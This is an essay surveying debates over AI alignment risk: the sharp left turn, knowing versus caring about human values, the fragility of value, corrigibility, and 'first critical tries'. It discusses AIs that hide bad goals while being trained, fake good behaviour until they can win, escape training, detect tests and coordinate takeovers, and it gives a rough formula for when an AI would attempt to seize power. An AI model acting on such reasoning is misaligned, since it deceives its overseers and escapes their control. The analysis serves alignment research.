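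The team suggested ways this might happen. An AI might start learning outside the training process, for instance by writing notes to itself that build up over time. Or many of its skills might depend on one it lacks, such as an understanding of its own situation, and become far more effective once it gains that.

Pope's argument about culture therefore mainly challenges an optional part of the case. One of the DeepMind researchers later wrote that the team's broader account of how AI could cause a catastrophe requires abilities that generalize far and humans who fail to intervene, but does not require the generalization to be abrupt. It also doesn't require every alignment technique to fail. A weaker failure would be enough, such as interpretability tools being unable to detect deceptive reasoning.

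The team also proposed that developers look for a model with good goals before the transition and then rely on it to protect those goals, since an agent has a reason to keep its goals from changing. Instrumental convergence would then work in humanity's favour. A commenter objected that an AI would keep its goals through a sharp left turn, but they would stop producing what people wanted, because what people wanted was never the best way to satisfy them. In the symbols above, the AI would protect *u*, which was never the same as *v*. Vika accepted that this was a significant challenge and answered that a model with a strong enough wish to be helpful would ask for guidance when its understanding of the world changed. The plan's chance of working therefore depends on how likely the AI's original goal is to be close enough to the intended one.

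### Is judging easier than doing?

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Beren Millidge, 2024) challenges the second hypothesis more directly. Training from human feedback uses a reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and a second model, the policy, which learns to produce answers that score well. Millidge noticed a passing remark in a paper on this method that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. He thinks this holds widely, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

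Part of Millidge's evidence is that reward models work well even though companies put little effort into them and they are often only a small addition to the main network, sometimes a single layer. This would make sense if language models had already learned about human values during their general training, as he thinks they do, since people write about their values constantly. He also appeals to complexity theory, where checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. He adds that a judge who is unsure can assume the worst without losing much, whereas an agent that has to get something done in an uncertain world can't be so cautious.

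His remaining reasons are about people. He argues that few human problems come from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones, and that young children know what they want long before they can get it. These comparisons are weaker. A child only has to know her own desires, but an aligned AI has to keep track of someone else's.

Byrnes makes the best case for Millidge with an example. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he certainly has an opinion about making one. If people can pass on their preferences at all, they can pass on preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. The training data would then pull *u* towards *v*, even for options the AI does not have yet. So Millidge is disputing Soares's claim that nothing pulls an AI's goal towards human aims.

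Millidge acknowledges that a policy trained directly against a reward model can find cases where the reward model is wrong, especially if the policy is the more powerful network, which he says is typical of current systems. He also doesn't claim to understand fully how training puts values into an agent. An AI might also judge outcomes very well without acting on its judgments. His argument makes it much less likely that advanced AIs will be confused about what people want, but it doesn't show that they will want the same things.

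### Who is watching while the AI learns?

Byrnes tries to explain how Soares and Millidge could each be right. He begins with what he calls autonomous learning. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new information. They generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and accumulate them, so that new ideas build on old ones. Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture covers generating and sharing ideas but leaves out selecting and accumulating them. An AI that can only absorb and pass on human knowledge will stay fairly near it, but one that also selects and accumulates ideas could go arbitrarily far beyond it.

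He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and replaces it with a story. A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She gives them brains that learn and innate drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, and tests them in Africa until they reliably spread their genes. She then leaves and returns in 2025 to find that they have ice cream and video games, and take Ozempic because they don't like the hunger she gave them. Although she designed them carefully, many of them want things she would never have predicted.

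In this version Ev stands for the programmers, and a human lifetime of learning stands for an AI's training. Her creatures had the same brains throughout, so the story does not depend on recursive self-improvement. They surprised her because they kept inventing new options for themselves while she was away, and Byrnes thinks her absence is the real source of the two sides' disagreement. Millidge's argument suits an AI that people supervise closely, because they can work out what they think of each discovery it makes and tell it. Soares's argument suits an AI that discovers things on its own for a long time, repeatedly changing its ideas and options with no one correcting it.

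An optimist can say that humans will stay involved at nearly every step. Byrnes agrees that people use today's models this way but doesn't expect it to last, because companies will want AIs that can work things out alone. He adds that anyone who expects AIs to take over alignment research completely is already assuming such AIs. An optimist can also say that such an AI will use its inventiveness only on its assigned problem and won't rethink its own motives. Byrnes finds this "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". Developers might also do better than Ev, who had no interpretability tools and never managed to make fitness an explicit goal. Byrnes says only that such ideas are not completely certain to cause extinction, and he leans pessimistic overall.

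Byrnes describes one more way out, which he calls a cop-out. Developers could try to give AIs social and moral drives that people are happy with, then accept whatever the AIs come to want after learning and reflection. Most people are similarly content to leave the future to the next generation of humans without knowing what it will choose to do. Byrnes does not think present training methods would lead to such AIs by default.

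He expects a less abrupt transition than Soares did in 2022. He would bet that it takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he expects people to waste the time. He also wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models could not yet select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. For example, no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. AI has since proved several famous ones, so it is clearly much better at generating and selecting ideas than it was. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because software can reliably check a formal proof, and no comparable check exists for military strategy or running a business.

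Accumulation would change most if models kept learning after release, a process called continual learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes three ways such a model's goals could drift. Its developers could lose control over how it generalizes from new experience. It could reflect on its objectives and revise them into something more systematic. Goals could also spread from one copy to another through a shared memory. All three would weaken the supervision that Millidge's argument depends on, but companies have strong reasons to build such systems anyway. Byrnes observes that an AI chief executive would have to keep figuring out new things in areas its designers could not have tested in advance.

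## If an AI understands human values, will it share them?

Language models already understand human values well, and critics often count this as evidence against the pessimists. Suppose someone asks a model how to get an old woman out of a burning house. It recommends calling the fire brigade and leading her out by a route clear of the flames. The person then asks whether blowing up the house would also work, since the blast would get her out too. The model answers that it wouldn't, because her family want her alive and unhurt. Suppose this model, which we can call the adviser, answers every moral question about as well as a thoughtful person would.

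The burning house comes from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The rescuer there is an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to make a chosen outcome happen. It takes no instructions in English, so its owner uses a photo to identify his mother and sets the goal of getting her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The adviser would reject both plans, though nobody gave it a list of forbidden rescues.

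Whether that is reassuring depends on the difference between knowing human values and caring about them. As before, let *u* be the ranking by which an AI chooses and *v* the ranking its makers wanted it to have. Let *m* be the AI's prediction of how people would rank the same options. An AI knows human values if *m* is close to *v*, and it cares about them if *u* is close to *v*. The adviser's answers show that its *m* is very accurate. People disagree about how much we can infer from those answers about its *u*, or about the *u* of any more powerful AI that people might build with its help.

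### Barnett's argument and MIRI's reply

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then the leading language model, should make MIRI's leaders more optimistic. His argument concerned what he called the value identification problem, which is to specify a function that scores outcomes much as ordinary people would. He did not claim that MIRI's leaders had expected a superintelligence to fail to understand people.

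Solving that problem takes more than an AI that understands values, because such an AI might lie about what it knows or keep silent. When asked, GPT-4 would say which outcomes were good or bad, nearly as reliably as an average person. Barnett inferred that developers would soon have a usable "human value function" that they could, in principle, connect to some other system. He did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values. An instruction can fail because it does not capture what the speaker wants, or because the listener does not want to obey it. Barnett thought MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that the first had turned out to be easier than expected.

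Yudkowsky replied below the post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He said he had stressed the complexity of human values because all of it has to get into an AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, since the bearings might be a real part of the machine but were never the obstacle to building it.

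The slogan for this reply is the title of Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, in which the genie is a superintelligence.

### Checking the older texts

The older texts support Barnett on several points. "Value Specification" was one of three headings for technical problems in the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. In the Google talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this fairly realistic, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. He said the critical work was mostly designing a good process for learning values and making sure the AI's search for the best action was properly connected to the result.

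*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) also described ways that learning values from examples might fail. It repeated a classic parable about a program that seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden among trees, but had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Similarly, a system trained on examples of happy people might conclude that anything human-shaped that says it is happy is valuable, and build smiling animatronic dolls. It might also spend a week asking its programmers about wind patterns, and ask whether brains matter only after they had lost interest. The adviser already knows that brains matter more than wind patterns. Anyone who learned about the problem from these examples would reasonably have expected AI to take longer to learn this.

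But the same paper also supports MIRI. In the introduction, Soares writes that an intelligent system must be "purposefully constructed" to pursue human intentions, and that understanding them isn't enough. Later, he considers a system that models people well enough to work out that they care about brains, and writes that the trouble would be getting it to use this information in exactly the right way. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in 2023, eight years after the paper appeared.

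Bensinger made a similar case about Barnett's other quotations. One came from a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky imagined an AI built to produce smiles. At first it makes people happy. After an upgrade it asks whether it may inject them with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then considers altering people's brains to make their own opiates, realizes that the programmers would stop it, and behaves reassuringly. This AI speaks English and knows what its programmers want, so the story is about a bad goal, not poor understanding. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay making a similar point, that the Outcome Pump is not an AI.

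Bensinger's 2013 essay has held up less well. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger asks why programmers could not tell a young AI to adopt better values once it was clever enough to understand them. He answers that they would have to write that instruction in code too, before the AI could know what they meant. This assumes that an AI comes to understand values late in its development. But language models understood values while they were still far too weak to threaten anyone, so programmers can now refer to "what the adviser would approve of" without defining it. Yudkowsky admits that he did not foresee GPT-4.

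Barnett is therefore right that a problem MIRI presented as hard has become easier, but MIRI's main worry was always a different problem. How much the pessimists should change their minds depends on how much of the total difficulty each problem accounts for. Soares has long said that most of alignment is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, which he guesses is 80 percent or more of the problem. If he is right, even a perfect value function would remove only a small part of the difficulty. But that figure is his own judgment, and Barnett's evidence cannot test it because that evidence concerns the other part of the problem.

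### Using the adviser as a judge

Many commenters on Barnett's post agreed that the adviser's knowledge does not make a more powerful AI care, but thought developers could use that knowledge to help make one care. For example, the adviser could score every rescue plan that a more capable AI, the planner, designs, and training could reinforce the plans that score highly. One commenter pointed out that the instruction "ask the model what's good" is very short, so programmers no longer have to write something that captures the complexity of human values.

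Bensinger asked what the adviser adds, since an AI could always have asked a human. Commenters reasonably replied that a person on the telephone is slow and has only a vague idea of what the planner is doing, while the adviser can read everything the planner writes and judge millions of plans. Developers could also build both from the same network, so that the planner would have the adviser's understanding built in.

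Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an even more direct use for an AI's early understanding of human values, called motivational scaffolding. *Superintelligence 20*, a summary for an online reading group, explains it as giving a machine temporary values, then replacing them with the intended ones once its concepts are sophisticated enough. Language models gained their abilities in an order that suits this plan well, but someone would still have to replace the values.

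Training on the adviser's scores would help only if the planner came to want what the scores reward. In the comments on the post, Bensinger doubted that this would happen, citing Yudkowsky's argument that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. The commenter 1a3orn objected that trainers can penalize whatever they choose. If a model learns never to lie, but its trainers think it should lie to Nazis hunting fugitives, they can penalize it until it learns the exception. Trainers can give finer feedback as the model's mistakes become subtler, so a model should be able to learn what people want in as much detail as it learns facts.

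Bensinger replied with the example of an AI trained to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it comes to want as many digits of pi as possible instead, and believes that making diamonds is currently the best way to get them. It would make exactly as many diamonds as the AI its trainers hoped for, so they would have nothing to punish. Likewise, a planner that cared only about digits could rescue old women flawlessly as long as it thought its trainers would otherwise change it. The example shows that good scores can't rule out bad goals, but not that training would often produce such an AI, which must already have a long-term goal of its own and know enough about its situation to hide it.

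Another commenter suggested how to think about the likelihood. Suppose that training tends to find the simplest goal that earns a high score, where simplicity means how little information it takes to pick out the goal given what the AI already knows about the world. Let *K*(*g*) be that amount for a goal *g*, in bits. If each additional bit halves a goal's chances, the odds of getting human values *v* rather than some rival goal *r* are

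$$\frac{P(v)}{P(r)} = 2^{K(r) - K(v)}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ignorant AI needs 1,010 bits to pick out human values and 1,000 to pick out "whatever the adviser scores highly". An AI that understands the world well might need only 20 and 10. Both goals have become far easier to describe, but the ten-bit gap remains, so the odds against human values are still 1,024 to 1. A model's understanding therefore makes the right goal available to training, but not necessarily the most likely result. If human values were simpler by ten bits instead, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in their favour. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula only shows what the two sides would need to find out.

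The distinction between knowing and caring is also hard to apply to the adviser itself. When it refuses to help someone set fire to a neighbour's house, it acts on its knowledge of right and wrong. One commenter asked how anyone could know that such a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, thinks that current models do care about our preferences. In his view, the problem was always getting powerful AIs to care robustly, meaning that they care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, generalize correctly, and still care when they search much harder for the best option. He said he would be impressed by a model that nobody could trick into misbehaving, even without separate filters on its inputs or outputs. This version of the worry is easier to test than the claim that models don't really care. It also raises the question of how accurate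 an AI's values must be before it is safe to let it search that hard.

### Why small errors might be fatal

The pessimists' answer rests on the fragility of value. Soares defines this as the thesis that human values are complex, meaning they do not all follow from some simple principle, and fragile, meaning that getting one dimension of them wrong could destroy nearly all the available value. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates this complexity with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, and claims that nobody could write the list as one page of Python code.

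The fragility comes from optimization. In his 2015 paper, Soares discussed Bill Hibbard's proposal to train a system to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then have a superintelligence produce as much of it as possible. Soares compared the possible outcomes by the number, size and moral worth of the happy-looking human shapes in them. In ordinary life, these shapes hardly vary in size and nearly all have the moral worth of a person, so counting them measures human happiness well. But the system maximizes only the count. If the material in each figure grows with the cube of its height, shrinking the figures from two metres to two millimetres allows a billion times as many from the same material. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

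The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Soares quotes, writes that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about those variables. Adding prohibitions doesn't change what the system is trying to maximize. If programmers require real humans, the system may drug them, and if the programmers forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

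The adviser is a much better judge than Hibbard's recognizer, but a strong enough search could still defeat it. Suppose it wrongly gives its highest score to one terrible plan in every million, and the planner examines *N* plans at random and picks the best-scoring one. The chance that at least one of these traps is among them is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{N}.$$

If the planner looks at ten plans, the chance that it finds a trap is about 0.001 percent. If it looks at ten million, the chance is over 99.99 percent, and it cannot tell the trap from a good plan with the same score. A clever planner does not search at random, so it might find the errors much sooner. The adviser is equally accurate in both searches, but its errors matter more in the larger one because the planner chooses from the plans with the highest scores. Developers could use a stronger adviser, but they would then have to find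 out whether it gives its honest opinion.

Soares made a related point to Barnett. He did not think that an ordinary person could directly name something safe for a superintelligence to maximize either, and he was not asking for an AI with better moral judgment than a person. We learn little about which strange futures people would endorse after long reflection from their answers to questions such as whether to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgment, and pointed out that in 2007 Yudkowsky had described the target as the judgments "you would make". Barnett's reading of the 2007 essay is fair, but the calculation above applies to any judge that makes mistakes, including a human one.

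Yudkowsky's 2022 list appears to conflict with this, because in it he would accept an AI that only roughly shares human aims as long as it leaves survivors. He reconciles the two by distinguishing between kinds of AI. A "sovereign" AI runs the future without accepting correction, so its values would have to be exactly right. A corrigible AI, which accepts correction, has imperfect values but still doesn't kill everyone. The pessimists agree that developers should aim for corrigibility, but expect them to fail at that too.

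### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, took up this distinction in an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, on how human-like an AI's motives have to be. He accepts for the sake of argument that an AI optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals will produce a result worth almost nothing to humans. He also thinks that AIs built with present methods will probably have somewhat alien motives. But he denies that disaster follows, because developers can aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, which he thinks leaves much more room for error.

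Suppose a fire service puts the adviser in charge of rescues across a city, and it could save more people by secretly taking over the traffic lights and the telephone network. An AI that cares only about outcomes would decide by comparing the futures with and without the takeover. Carlsmith wants an AI that considers the action itself and declines because nobody has authorized it. He compares this to a person who won't tell a lie now even if refusing means telling five later. Such an AI would also let its operators switch it off, even though it then couldn't follow their instructions later.

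An AI like this could have strange reasons for refusing. On specially doctored pictures, image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, yet they are reliable enough to be useful on new photographs. Similarly, the adviser has to refuse only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, and its makers can limit how many of those it meets.

Carlsmith also questions a step in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated desires will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and so will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that having a reason to seize power is different from deciding to do it. He lists four things that matter, which one can put into a rough formula. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *A* the value to the AI of the power it would gain, *F* its dislike of a failed attempt, *I* its aversion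 to the methods required, and *S* how satisfied it would be if it cooperated. It makes the attempt only if

$$pA - (1 - p)F - I > S.$$

Suppose *A* is 10, *S* is 9 and *F* is 20, and the AI has found a method to which it has no aversion. If success is certain, it goes ahead, because 10 is more than 9. With a one-in-ten chance of failure, the left side falls to 7 and it cooperates. The pessimists' conclusion requires *p* to be close to 1 and at least one method to have a low *I*. These conditions fit a superintelligence facing an unprepared world reasonably well, but they fit AIs of intermediate ability less well, and Carlsmith mainly wants to make those AIs safe so that they can help with the next generation. He adds that in the pessimists' scenario even an AI with perfect human values would take over, because it could do more good that way.

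The pessimists have two main answers. One is that powerful AIs will tend to act as if they were maximizing a single consistent ranking of outcomes, since an AI that doesn't will sometimes pay for a series of trades that leave it where it started. Carlsmith thinks an AI can avoid most such losses while still judging actions as well as outcomes, and that the remaining losses may be too small to matter. He notes that charisma and energy do more for a person's success than immunity to such trades. The other answer is that corrigibility is an unnatural thing to learn. Yudkowsky wrote below Barnett's post that ideas such as corrigibility and low impact are not part of everyday life, so a model won't pick them up from human writing as it picks up ordinary morality. A commenter replied that people write about these ideas too, and that corrigibility is largely an elaboration of "keep doing what these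 people say". The adviser could certainly explain corrigibility, but that again shows only that it understands the concept.

Carlsmith thinks a more serious difficulty is that companies will want AIs that pursue distant goals tenaciously, and such an AI will treat its own scruples as obstacles. If the adviser won't lie but badly wants control of the telephone network, it may find a way to get it by telling only the truth. Soares found the same problem with patching Hibbard's goal, and it would remain even if the adviser's scruples were exactly those of a good human. Carlsmith suggests giving AIs distant goals only as part of following an instruction, but he doesn't claim that this removes the tension.

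He also admits that alien motives would make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a situation its makers have never tested, and that his argument offers no new protection against an AI that fakes good behaviour. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances to seize power, and if humanity ever ends up in that position, he wants it to get out quickly.

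## Why would there be only one critical try?

The first critical try comes when people begin to rely on powerful AIs to turn down chances to seize power. In point 3 of his list, Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn much from weaker systems, whose failures won't kill everyone. But once an AI can defeat humanity, a bad enough failure leaves nobody to learn from it. Methods tested only on weaker systems must therefore work the first time anyone uses them on a stronger one. Yudkowsky thinks that if researchers could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

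Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, puts the threshold at the point where an AI gains what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed in taking over the world if it chose to try. Until an AI crosses this threshold, which is the level *d* from Yudkowsky's strategic argument, people are safe from it whatever it wants because it can't win, but after that their safety depends on it choosing not to try. Carlsmith adds that developers may not know when they are crossing the threshold.

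### What "one try" can mean

The phrase can mean that a failure above *d* is irreversible, that studying systems below *d* teaches us too little about systems above it, or that AI will pass *d* in a sudden jump.

Irreversibility is hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove much. Barnett objected that every danger of extinction is irreversible, so calling AI a "one-shot" problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction problem. Carlsmith similarly argues that anyone who sips from a bottle of water is making a critical try on the assumption that it contains no deadly poison, but this is no reason to worry, because the assumption is almost certainly true. He also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough.

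Let *f* be the chance that an alignment method fails when someone first uses it above *d*. If people had *k* independent tries, the chance that all of them failed would be

$$f^{k}.$$

Having only one try matters a lot if *f* is 90 percent, since twenty tries would bring the chance of total failure down to about 12 percent, but it matters little if *f* is 1 percent. The pessimists therefore need a reason to think *f* is high, and part of that reason is their claim that people can learn too little from weaker systems. A jump would support this claim, since lessons from an AI far below *d* might be useless for one far above it. But the claim doesn't require a jump if lessons can also fail to carry over from an AI just below *d* to one just above it.

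In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), Yudkowsky tries to separate these ideas by comparing alignment to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929 to stop a German invasion. The French left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans crossed faster than that, and France fell. The French had learned from experience in the First World War, and the invasion was continuous, with one battalion following another, but they could not go back to 1929 and extend the line.

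This shows that a problem can be one-shot without a jump or total ignorance, but not that one-shot problems usually end badly. A commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one chance in the Ardennes, and its plan worked.

### The dispute over fast takeoff

A fast takeoff is a rapid passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The usual reason to expect one is that an AI good enough at AI research could build a better successor, which would be better still at building the next. Enthusiasts and critics often call a fast takeoff "foom". Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it in a long series of blog posts that MIRI later published as a book. People still disagree about it. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls it almost the default story of AI progress, but argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

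The question came up again with Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier called fast takeoff a key part of MIRI's story and complained that the book gave it two sentences in the introduction and never defended it. She noted that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, whereas it has spent years there. She argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal." She reported that Yudkowsky had read an earlier version of the review and told her his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff, but she said she disagreed.

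Max Harms, who works at MIRI, took Yudkowsky's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He imagines that astronomers have only recently spotted a deadly asteroid, leaving time for one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and much relevant knowledge, but they still get only one attempt because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. This would be true even if the mission closely resembled earlier ones.

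Harms then gives the strongest version he can of Collier's argument. Developers would meet weaker AIs first, fail with some of them, and improve their skills, as video game players do by fighting minor enemies before the final one. He agrees that this would help and would like the period of weaker AIs to last a long time. But he doesn't count it as a second try, because developers who learn something useful from a weak AI's failed takeover still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

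That seems right about what counts as a try, but the asteroid is a less helpful comparison for the size of *f*. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that, with enough warning, people could practise on harmless asteroids, and that the lessons would surely carry over because one space rock behaves much like another. So the comparison shows that a failure can be irreversible even where practice would probably work.

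In the comments on Harms's post, Collier admitted that her wording about foom had been too extreme, but she still thought the book's case required "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. She pointed to its story, in which a company has its new AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours. Sable works out how to get round its training and escape, then takes over the world. Harms had said that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a story without an intelligence explosion before the takeover, to show that they didn't need one. Another defender of the book compared Sable's advantage over earlier models to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and noted that earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining. Collier replied that if Sable is only a stronger version of those models, what people learned from them ought to help contain it.

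Her main complaint was about certainty. She thinks there is a strong argument that people *might* be fine because progress will be gradual, and she would have agreed with a book that called the chance of extinction unacceptably high. Harms agreed that the book does not show that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and said it is hard to know how advanced alignment science will be when someone first builds it. This is a substantial concession from a MIRI researcher, because a 90 percent estimate requires a fairly confident forecast of how advanced that science will be.

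### Could there be no critical moment at all?

Another commenter on Harms's post went further than Collier, arguing that power will pass gradually to many AI systems, none of them decisive, and that people will correct the faults of each as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, misbehaved in 2023. The commenter compared this to genetically engineering humans. Each generation might be a little more able than the last and come to hold more wealth and more offices, but nobody would ever build "the superhuman" and then see it seize the world.

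In 2024, Carlsmith considered the possibility that a single AI might never be able to take over. He thinks people should try to keep it that way by making sure the rest of the world stays strong relative to any one system. But a group of AIs might be able to take over together. Even AIs that never communicated might disempower humanity if enough of them grabbed power at about the same time, perhaps because a war had left governments weak. If they did so over a longer period, people would have more time to deal with each one.

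The need for defence makes it harder to avoid having a group of AIs that could take over together. Someone who wants protection from a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent guard, and the hacker and the guard could join forces. Carlsmith thinks that if development continues without slowing, some set of AIs will probably become able to take over by coordinating. There would then be a critical moment, but many AIs would have to go wrong instead of one.

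Gradual progress spreads power among more AI systems, but how much this helps depends on whether those systems would go wrong independently. Suppose a takeover needs ten AIs and each has a 50 percent chance of being willing. If their choices are unrelated, the chance that all ten are willing is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. If they are copies of one model with the same goals, the chance is 50 percent. Gradual progress doesn't by itself make the systems different from each other.

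### Just below the threshold and just above it

Yudkowsky expects lessons to carry over badly mainly because any test people can survive differs from the real situation by being survivable. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't reveal whether they can be trusted with a billion, even if their character stays the same. An AI that reasons well will likewise know when it is too weak to win, so its behavior then doesn't reveal how it would act once it could win.

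The rough formula for when an AI would attempt a takeover shows how sharp the change could be. With the same values as in the earlier example, the AI makes the attempt only if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

$$10p - 20(1-p) > 9,$$

which means that *p* must exceed about 97 percent. As the AI's abilities slowly improve, it cooperates at 95 percent and attacks at 98 percent. Its values have not changed, and its developers' long record of good behaviour was accurate. So continuous progress in ability doesn't guarantee a continuous change in behaviour.

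But the same formula gives Collier some support. An AI that hardly minded failing (a dislike of 1 instead of 20) and got little from cooperating (a satisfaction of 1 instead of 9) would make the attempt whenever *p* was above about 18 percent. It would often fail, and people would learn from its failures. Gradual progress is therefore much more informative if some misaligned AIs are rash, but less so if developers respond by training away the rashness and leave the bad goals in place.

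Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks alignment is unlike almost every other kind of engineering because an AI may be able to tell when it is being tested. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, he imagines a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and the engineers can't read the code. Ordinary rockets are too simple to detect whether they are being tested. Even so, NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because propellant vapour had leaked slowly during eleven months in space and then exploded. Yudkowsky argues from this case that excellent physics and careful testing weren't enough, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood valves.

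Optimists think the relevant step is much smaller than the one from today's AI to a superintelligence. lc argues in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* that methods for GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only had to handle the step from GPT-5.2 and will next have to handle the step from GPT-5.4 to its successor. A commenter replied that even such steps go wrong, and cited OpenAI's o3, a model with a reputation for lying. Later models improved on it, a kind of correction that people can make below *d* but could not count on making above it.

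Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, finds a related gap in the book. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he accepts something like the claim that building superintelligence with present techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But by the time anyone builds it, researchers may have had powerful AIs for years and have seen many of them misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that this experience would make no difference, and he says they hardly discuss the question. He also thinks their arguments are much stronger for a vastly superhuman AI than for one that is barely superhuman. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a route that depends on this distinction, in which people first align an AI that can replace human researchers, and that AI solves the remaining problems.

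Another commenter on Shlegeris's review compared such plans to going from alchemy to landing on the moon at the first attempt in about three years, and called this "only moderately crazy". Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, wrote below Yudkowsky's essay that the disagreement is about how much carries over. Both sides accept that some lessons do. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal from weaker systems, while Yudkowsky expects them to learn far too little. Greenblatt criticizes the essay for giving no way to tell how much they will learn, and the historical cases don't help because they are about other technologies.

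Those cases don't suggest that first attempts nearly always fail, either. A former aerospace engineer in the same comments gave figures for cubesats, small satellites that universities and companies build from standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact or lost it within days. The failure rate later dropped to around 20 percent, which the commenter attributed mostly to teams launching the same designs repeatedly. Retries clearly matter, but an *f* above 90 percent requires alignment to be much harder than building a small satellite, and having only one try doesn't show that it is.

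### What a slower pace would change

Suppose that AI ability rises at a rate *r*, and that developers need a time *T* to study a system and correct its faults. If they never wait, AI will have advanced by

$$r \times T$$

before they can apply what they learned. Slowing down makes this distance shorter, so each system teaches more about the next. The author of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* expects developers to use each generation of AI to help make its successor safe, and therefore prefers continuous progress even if it is fairly fast. Harms also wants a slower pace, but he stresses that Monday's work on alignment has to remain relevant on Tuesday.

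Smaller steps don't remove the danger if there are more of them. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because AIs will help build their successors and any generation might be misaligned. Two independent tries that each have a one-in-three chance of failure already give

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{2} \approx 56\%.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a slower pace replaces one leap that has a 90 percent chance of failure with ten steps. If each step has a 5 percent chance of failure, the total risk falls to about 40 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, the total risk is about 89 percent, almost the same as for the single leap. A slowdown therefore has to make each step much safer, which it can do only if people use the time well.

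Kokotajlo suggests that developers could make a try less of a *first* try by running realistic tests that the AI can't tell from real use. They could also make it less *critical* by using monitoring, layers of backup, and payments that give AIs a reason to cooperate, so that a misaligned AI would be less likely to win. He places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, which might catch a bad AI before it is too late.

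Even people who expect a gradual transition don't necessarily expect much time for this. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. According to a commenter on lc's post, he now thinks a slow takeoff is only 40 percent likely. Continuous progress can still be very fast. In *AI 2027*, companies automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo described the scenario as his team's best guess, at each moment, of what would most likely happen next.

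Kokotajlo seems to attribute only part of the danger to the single try itself. If people had to get one critical try right and the only other difficulty were their usual optimism about their own projects, he would put their chance of failure at about one in three. He puts it at 80 or 90 percent on the companies' current plans because he expects several such tries, because nobody understands the systems well, and above all because the companies are racing each other.

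## Why do these pessimists expect today's alignment methods to fail?

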